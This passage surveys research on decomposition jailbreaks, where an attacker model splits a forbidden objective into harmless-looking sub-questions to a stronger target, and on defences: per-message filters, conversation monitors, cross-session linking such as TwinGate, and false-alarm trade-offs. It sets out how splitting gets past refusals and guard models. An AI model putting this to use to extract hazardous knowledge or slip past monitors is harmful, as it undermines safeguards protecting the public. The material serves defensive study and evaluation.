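The improved attacker tests the paradox's second premise in a specialist subject. Brown and colleagues trained it on 700 examples of how o3-mini had split harmless exam questions into sub-questions. The training did not noticeably improve the small model's own answers. With six sub-questions and no stronger model, it scored 31.2%, compared with 29.2% before training. But with o3 as the target, the improved attack scored nearly 17 points higher than the basic one.

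Some of that increase may come from the larger number of sub-questions. Even so, a model that could barely beat guessing did not need to know the biology to write useful questions about it. A stronger model could answer them, and the answers led to the right choice.

The multiple-choice format made this easier because the attacker could ask about each option. Someone who knows that the party is on one of four dates can ask what else is happening on each date. An attacker with an open-ended objective has no such list, so the result may not apply to tasks where the hard part is finding the right steps.

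Splitting did worse than asking directly on ordinary WMDP questions, which strong models answer willingly, so extra computation alone does not explain the gains. Splitting helps an attacker get past refusals, but it can lose information.

### A stronger attacker needs the target less

In a further experiment, Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with larger open models and used six sub-questions per question.

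| Attacker model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |

Qwen3-235B scored 73% both with and without GPT-5's help. The small Qwen model reached only 45% to 51% with GPT-5's help, but about 15 to 20 points of that came from GPT-5, the target. A higher attack success rate can therefore go with a smaller contribution from the target, and upgrading the attacker between two tests could make the same target look less safe.

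The target's contribution appears largest with Llama, at 37 points for GPT-5 and 47 for Gemini 2.5. But Llama refused some of the questions when asked directly, so its score of 34% understates what it knew. Part of the gain may have come from splitting the questions, which helped the attacker get around Llama's own refusals. The fairer baseline would again be Llama answering its own sub-questions.

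Whether a question is too hard depends on which model is the attacker. The 50 questions were a good test of uplift for Qwen2.5-7B, but Qwen3-235B could already answer most of them.

### Measuring a change in the attacker's belief

Counting right answers ignores partial progress. Glukhov and colleagues instead measured leakage, which compares the probability the attacker assigns to the correct answer before and after it questions the target. This builds the attacker-alone baseline into the measure, because an attacker already certain of the right answer can gain nothing.

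The researchers selected 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions from WMDP that a guard model had labelled unsafe. The target was Llama 3.1 70B, with the guard model checking its inputs and outputs. The attacker asked three sub-questions, read the answers and then asked three more, so it could adapt its plan once. They left out questions on which the attacker was nearly certain from the start.

| Attack | Attacker model | Biology | Chemistry |
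|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Splitting | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| PAIR | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.16 |

For comparison, an attacker that starts with four equally likely options and becomes certain of the right one scores 1.39 (using natural logarithms). Splitting leaked more than PAIR in all four comparisons, although the difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be due to chance.

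The measure overstates leakage when the attacker is overconfident. Suppose the party could be on any of four dates, and after a useless conversation the attacker becomes certain of one of them at random. A quarter of the time, it is right and scores 1.39. The rest of the time, it assigns the true date a probability of 0, and the formula gives 0 rather than a penalty. The measured leakage therefore averages 0.35, even though the attacker has learned nothing.

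Several of the values are near or below 0.35, so on their own they are weak evidence that the target revealed anything. Mistral's 0.95 in biology is harder to explain by growing confidence alone. Running the same procedure with the attacker answering its own sub-questions would show how much of each score comes from that confidence.

Brown and colleagues argue that WMDP is a poor test of whether an attacker needs to split questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing, so an attacker could usually have asked the questions directly. In the leakage experiment, though, the guard model would have blocked the direct questions, so the attacker did have a reason to split them.

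### Who can check a specialist answer

Every estimate of the target's contribution depends on knowing whether the final answer is right. A party date is easy to check, but a chemical procedure may require a chemist. Jones and colleagues had 12,000 pieces of code to grade and used GPT-4 because paying security experts to label them all would have cost too much.

In the grading study by Wei's group, the graders' scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the automated judge's when they didn't see the judge's reasoning, and 0.90 when they did. Each grader had two hours for 40 results, or about three minutes per result, which is enough time to read an answer but hardly enough to check the science.

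Wei and colleagues report that the graders who did not see the reasoning were too lenient in judging whether a technical answer would be usable. Better information and deference to the judge would each raise the correlation, so the study cannot separate their effects.

A follow-up could attach persuasive arguments for the wrong grade to some of the results. Graders who had learned something useful should reject at least some of these arguments, while graders who simply defer would accept them. The researchers could also ask chemists and biologists to grade the results without seeing the judge's reasoning. Until someone does this, 0.52 is the better estimate of independent agreement, although it reflects the graders' limited expertise as well as the judge's errors.

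The correlation also covers all four grades, from refusal to full success. Graders can agree with the judge about refusals, which are easy to recognise, but disagree about whether an answer is complete. The distinction between partial and full success matters most for the attacker-alone check, because it determines which column an objective goes in.

Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem only if the official answers are right. In the benchmark of 50 questions, those answers come from agreement among three models, and the later difficulty filter can increase the share that are wrong. Suppose 1,000 questions reach that filter and 20 have a wrong official answer. The filter keeps about 4% of the other 980, or 39. If weak models disagree with half of the wrong official answers, it also keeps 10 faulty questions, and the share of faulty questions rises from 2% to about 20%.

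Some evidence suggests that the real share is lower. Across ten models, scores on the benchmark closely followed scores on other difficult biology tests, with a rank correlation of 0.94. That would be surprising if many of the official answers were wrong, but strong models can share the same mistakes. Checking 50 answers would take biologists far less work than grading thousands of free-form texts.

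## Detecting intent spread over many questions

A target model can help a lot with a forbidden objective even when each of its answers looks harmless on its own. Safeguards that check one message at a time let these answers through, so researchers have tried to detect the objective from the questions taken together.

### Filters that read one message

A per-message filter scores each question on its own. In the office example, it cannot distinguish the attacker's three questions about room bookings, catering orders and staff leave from the same questions sent by ordinary employees. A more accurate per-message filter would have the same problem, because the attacker and the employees differ only in what else they ask.

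In practice, an attacker's sub-questions often differ a little from ordinary questions, and a filter can detect some of the difference. Brown and colleagues measured this with Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters. They used AUC, the probability that the filter scores a randomly chosen harmful message higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect filter has an AUC of 1. The AUC was 0.71 for jailbreak messages but only 0.60 for sub-questions. Training the filter on a fifth of the messages raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

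The harmless messages in this test came from WMDP questions, which also concern hazardous science. They are harder to tell apart from an attack than requests for recipes would be, so the filter might do better on ordinary traffic. But the filter was trained on examples of the same attacks, an advantage it would often lack in real use.

Wei and colleagues tested several existing defences against CKA-Agent, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target. Neither a guard model nor programs that reword or slightly alter each message did much to stop the attack. Circuit Breaker, which responds to harmful content in a model's internal signals, was the most effective, but Wei and colleagues consider it inadequate too.

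Li and colleagues found that the way an attacker organises an objective determines whether it can be detected in one message, over a whole session or only across sessions. Besides filtering each message, a service can have the target model read the whole conversation before it answers, have a separate monitor score the conversation as it grows, or link questions from different sessions. Any of these three methods could work if the attacker asks all three party questions in one conversation, but only linking the questions can help if each arrives in a new conversation.

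### When the target reads the whole conversation

Wei and colleagues tested the first remedy by changing what the target could read. In the ordinary version of CKA-Agent, the target receives each sub-question without the earlier ones. In a second version, it also received the conversation that led to the question. In a third, it had the conversation and a warning that harmless questions might together serve a harmful purpose. These are the attack's success rates on the 126 HarmBench objectives:

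| Target | Question alone | With history | With history and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8% | 92.1% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8% | 96.0% | 84.1% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 97.6% | 78.6% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.0% | 88.9% | 78.6% |

History alone helped GPT-oss-120B most, reducing the attack's success by 19 percentage points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the warning made more difference than the history. On StrongREJECT, history and warning together lowered the rates by 10 to 16 points.

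With history and the warning, the attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 did not fully succeed on 27 objectives. The judge classed 20 of these results as partial successes, two as vague and only five as refusals, so the warned model apparently still gave the attacker some help in most cases.

Wei and colleagues conclude that current models can't reliably infer a harmful purpose from a series of harmless questions, even when they see the whole series. The attack success rates may overstate the remaining danger, though, because the attacker model could fulfil 98 of the 126 objectives alone. With the history and the warning, the attack succeeded on 99 objectives against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 92 against GPT-oss-120B, so these two targets may have contributed very little under those conditions.

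The experiment also used only attacks, so its success rates don't measure how often a warned model might become suspicious of legitimate users, such as a party planner or a chemistry student with a long list of questions.

### Monitors that follow a conversation

A separate monitor doesn't have to be helpful to the user, so its developer can design it for detection alone. The simplest kind gives each message a risk score $s_t$ and keeps a running total:

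$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + s_t - k).$$

The allowance $k$ is the score an ordinary message might get. The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes a threshold. Statisticians call this method a cumulative sum, or CUSUM.

Suppose $k$ is 0.3 and the threshold is 1. A conversation that moves gradually towards the party might have scores of 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The totals are 0, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.4, so the monitor raises an alarm at the fourth message, even though a filter that blocks only scores above 0.95 would allow all four. The questions about rooms, catering and leave might score 0.1 each, and the total would stay at 0. Adding up scores can detect gradual escalation, but it does not help when every message looks harmless. In a test on 6,000 conversations, *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) found that this type of monitor raised an alarm in 12.11% of successful attacks and 15.1% of the other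 conversations.

Other monitors read the questions together and judge what they could be for. *THRD* (2026) uses one component to judge whether the conversation shows harmful intent and another to check each answer after it is sent. If an answer might help with something harmful, the risk score rises for the next turn. The office assistant's list of bookings would still reach the attacker, but the question about catering would then get closer scrutiny. Checking answers after they are sent spares users a wait, and the design assumes that one partly helpful answer rarely completes an objective. It relies on the risk score rising enough before the attacker gets the last answer they need.

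A monitor also needs a category for conversations that look worrying but contain no forbidden request. *TRACE* (2026), which is unrelated to He and colleagues' attacker of the same name, includes one in its grading scale for conversations whose harmful direction is apparent but where a helpful answer to the current question would not itself be harmful. An objective split over many questions may never get past this grade, because even the last question can be harmless. A monitor that acts only after a harmful request would therefore act too late.

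At that stage, a system can do more than refuse. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes TrajSafe, a monitor that either lets a message pass or chooses one of eleven interventions. It can have the assistant ask what the information is for, answer in less detail or steer towards a safer subject. In one illustrative conversation of five turns, it intervened in the two about covert surveillance and let the other three pass. This single, selected example shows the intended behaviour but not how often the monitor makes mistakes.

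Measuring the performance of such monitors is difficult. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) tested a group of classifiers on 2,400 conversations, of which about half were attacks. When the classifiers read whole conversations, they reached an F1 score of 0.704. F1 combines recall, the share of attacks that a detector catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct:

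$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A detector that flagged every conversation in an evenly balanced set would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. The measured score is only slightly higher, perhaps partly because the classifiers had no training on conversations.

A detector trained on conversations might do much better than these early results suggest. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) examined how models represent harmfulness internally. The signals shifted during a conversation and often no longer matched those for single messages, which limits detectors built on single messages. But the harmful signals also became easier to separate from harmless ones as the conversation went on.

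Any monitor can catch more attacks by raising more alarms, so a fair comparison holds the false-alarm rate constant. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) made this comparison for 38 ways of reading harmfulness from the internal signals of 15 open models. The methods that were independent of a model's decision to refuse caught no more harmful reworded requests than the model's own refusals did. The test covered single messages, but conversation monitors need the same comparison. Researchers have started work on a shared test for them, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), which includes conversations made up of small subtasks.

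### Linking questions across sessions

Questions that arrive in separate sessions must be grouped before a monitor can judge them together, and the easiest way is to group them by customer account. Brown and colleagues tested a defence that scores every message with a per-message filter and keeps a list of each user's 30 most suspicious messages, however old. A language model then reads the list and decides whether the user is harmful.

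The simulated users had between 10 and 400 past messages each. The trained Llama Guard model's AUC rose from 0.76 for classifying single messages to 0.79 for classifying users from their list of messages. Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, was worse at classifying single messages, with an AUC of 0.71, but much better at classifying users, with an AUC of 0.86. Precision fell for all the classifiers when harmful questions made up a smaller share of a user's history. The defence also assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's messages to one account.

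Liao and colleagues instead link questions by their likely purpose. Their defence keeps a bank of past questions. When a new question arrives, an encoder model turns it into a list of numbers, which a program compares with the lists for past questions to find the closest questions. A second model then reads the new question with these and decides whether they serve a harmful objective.

Ordinary encoders group texts by subject, so they would put the question about catering near other questions about food. Liao and colleagues trained a small encoder on pairs of questions from the same objective, so it learned to put a question about catering near one about staff leave if both could serve the same plan. With this encoder, the ten nearest neighbours of a reworded test question included 65% of the other questions from the same objective, compared with 59% for the best general-purpose encoder,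 which was more than 25 times as large.

The second stage used one of four language models. For the last column of the table, the researchers skipped the encoder and gave the classifier five other questions from the same objective.

| Classifier | Recall with 1 neighbour | Recall with 5 neighbours | Precision with 5 neighbours | Recall with 5 correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 53.8% | 72.0% | 85.9% | 73.4% |
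| Qwen3 8B | 52.1% | 74.1% | 91.3% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.8% | 58.5% | 95.3% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 76.5% | 91.2% | 77.5% |

More neighbours helped every classifier. With five, the encoder came within 4 points of perfect matching, so a better encoder would add little recall in this test. The classifiers limited recall more, missing 22% to 38% of harmful cases even with five correct matches. The largest model was the least likely to label a case harmful, which gave it the best precision and the worst recall.

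Liao and colleagues then hid the test questions among 50,000 messages from real users. For about 96% of the test questions, the nearest neighbour came from the same objective. The figure fell to 77% when they added, for each test question, five similar-looking questions with other purposes. Similar questions are therefore a bigger problem than many unrelated ones. This part of the study measured which questions the encoder found, not how many ordinary users the classifier would have flagged.

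Such a bank raises privacy problems because the provider must store and search people's conversations. It may also combine a user's unrelated questions into something that looks harmful. Liao and colleagues present their method as a way to choose cases for closer inspection, not as a complete defence.

Grouping requests by account doesn't help if the attacker uses several accounts that the provider cannot connect. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) ignores identity and compares each request with everyone's earlier requests. It first uses one encoder to look for a nearly identical earlier request. If it finds one, it repeats its earlier decision, so that a popular innocent question does not become suspicious through repetition. Otherwise, it uses a second encoder, trained on split attacks, to look for an earlier request that might serve the same harmful objective, and blocks the new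 request if the match is close enough.

In the office example, the question about room bookings would pass because nothing related had come before it. TwinGate might then block the question about catering, even if it came from another account. In the tests, TwinGate first blocked an attack at request 2.65 on average, after the attacker had received one or two answers.

TwinGate blocked at least one request in more than 76% of attacks and fewer than 0.2% of innocent requests. Blocking one request doesn't always stop an attack, so Sun and colleagues also ran CKA-Agent against a target protected by TwinGate. CKA-Agent's success rate fell from about 99% to 9%. Attackers who knew how TwinGate worked and adapted to it had a success rate of at most 18%.

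These are the best results of any defence discussed here, but the attacks in TwinGate's training data also came from CKA-Agent. Leaving out one of the three models that split the objectives made little difference, so TwinGate did not simply learn one model's style. It could still do worse against a method that splits objectives differently.

Sun and colleagues also tested a sequential monitor that Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues had proposed for decomposition attacks. The monitor reads a sliding window of recent messages. It caught a fairly high share of attacks but wrongly flagged more than 10% of innocent requests. It could do much better within a single visible conversation, because Chen's group had designed it for one identifiable user's session and the test traffic did not identify users.

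### Why false alarms can outnumber attacks

A false-alarm rate of 10% might sound tolerable, but most users are innocent. If a share $\pi$ of conversations are attacks, and a monitor has recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, its precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}.$$

Suppose a company's assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month, and in 100 of them someone is trying to work out the date of a surprise party. A monitor catches 76 of the 100. The number of innocent people it flags depends on its false-alarm rate:

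| False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | Innocent conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76 | 9,990 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 76 | 999 | 7% |
| 0.2% | 76 | 200 | 28% |

Even the best of these monitors mostly flags people who are not attackers. If only ten conversations a month were attacks, its precision would fall to about 4%.

High precision in an experiment can be misleading, because test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of attacks than real traffic. In the study by Liao and colleagues, Qwen3 8B had a precision of 91.3%. If half of the test questions were harmful, its false-alarm rate was about 7%. With one harmful question in a thousand, the same classifier would have a precision of about 1%.

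It also matters whether a false-alarm rate applies to messages or to people. TwinGate's figure of 0.2% is an upper limit for single requests. If errors were independent at that rate, an employee who sent 500 messages a month would have a 63% chance of at least one wrong block that month. In reality, errors would probably fall more often on people whose work resembles an attack, so the employee who deals with the caterer would get many more than the accountant.

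A provider can limit the harm from false alarms by responding to alarms more mildly. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards react to a request, the system can switch to a less capable model instead of refusing. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, quotes early data from Anthropic in which more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback. Suppose 5% of sessions did involve a fallback, and one session in a thousand was malicious. Even if the safeguards caught every malicious session, 49 out of 50 sessions with a fallback would be innocent. Most of those innocent users would still get an answer, though a weaker one.

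Anthropic has since tried to reduce these errors. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, and that everyday health and educational questions benefited most. The figure counts all biology-related fallbacks, so the change in false alarms alone could differ somewhat.

When attackers and innocent users ask for the same things, better classifiers can reduce false alarms only up to a point. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that the trade-off between protection and blocking innocent users depends on whether the service can tell which requests belong together.

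### Multi-turn results in Anthropic's system cards

Developers also test their own models in conversations before release. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

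*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card, explains that Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, with classifiers added to Fable. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations. Some of Opus 5's answers were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted in contexts where it was trying to reduce harm. Extra detail could matter more in a decomposition attack than in an ordinary conversation, because the attacker collects details from many answers. In new multi-turn tests about elections, Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than its predecessor.

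Opus 5 also handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where a system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the developer interface without a system prompt. It did better in both single messages and conversations. This fits the experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which a written warning made all four targets more resistant.

For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new forms of misuse, and rated the model's overall performance on safeguards as comparable to Sonnet 4.6's. A multi-turn test takes place within one conversation, so good results aren't evidence that the provider would connect an attacker's questions if each came in a separate session.
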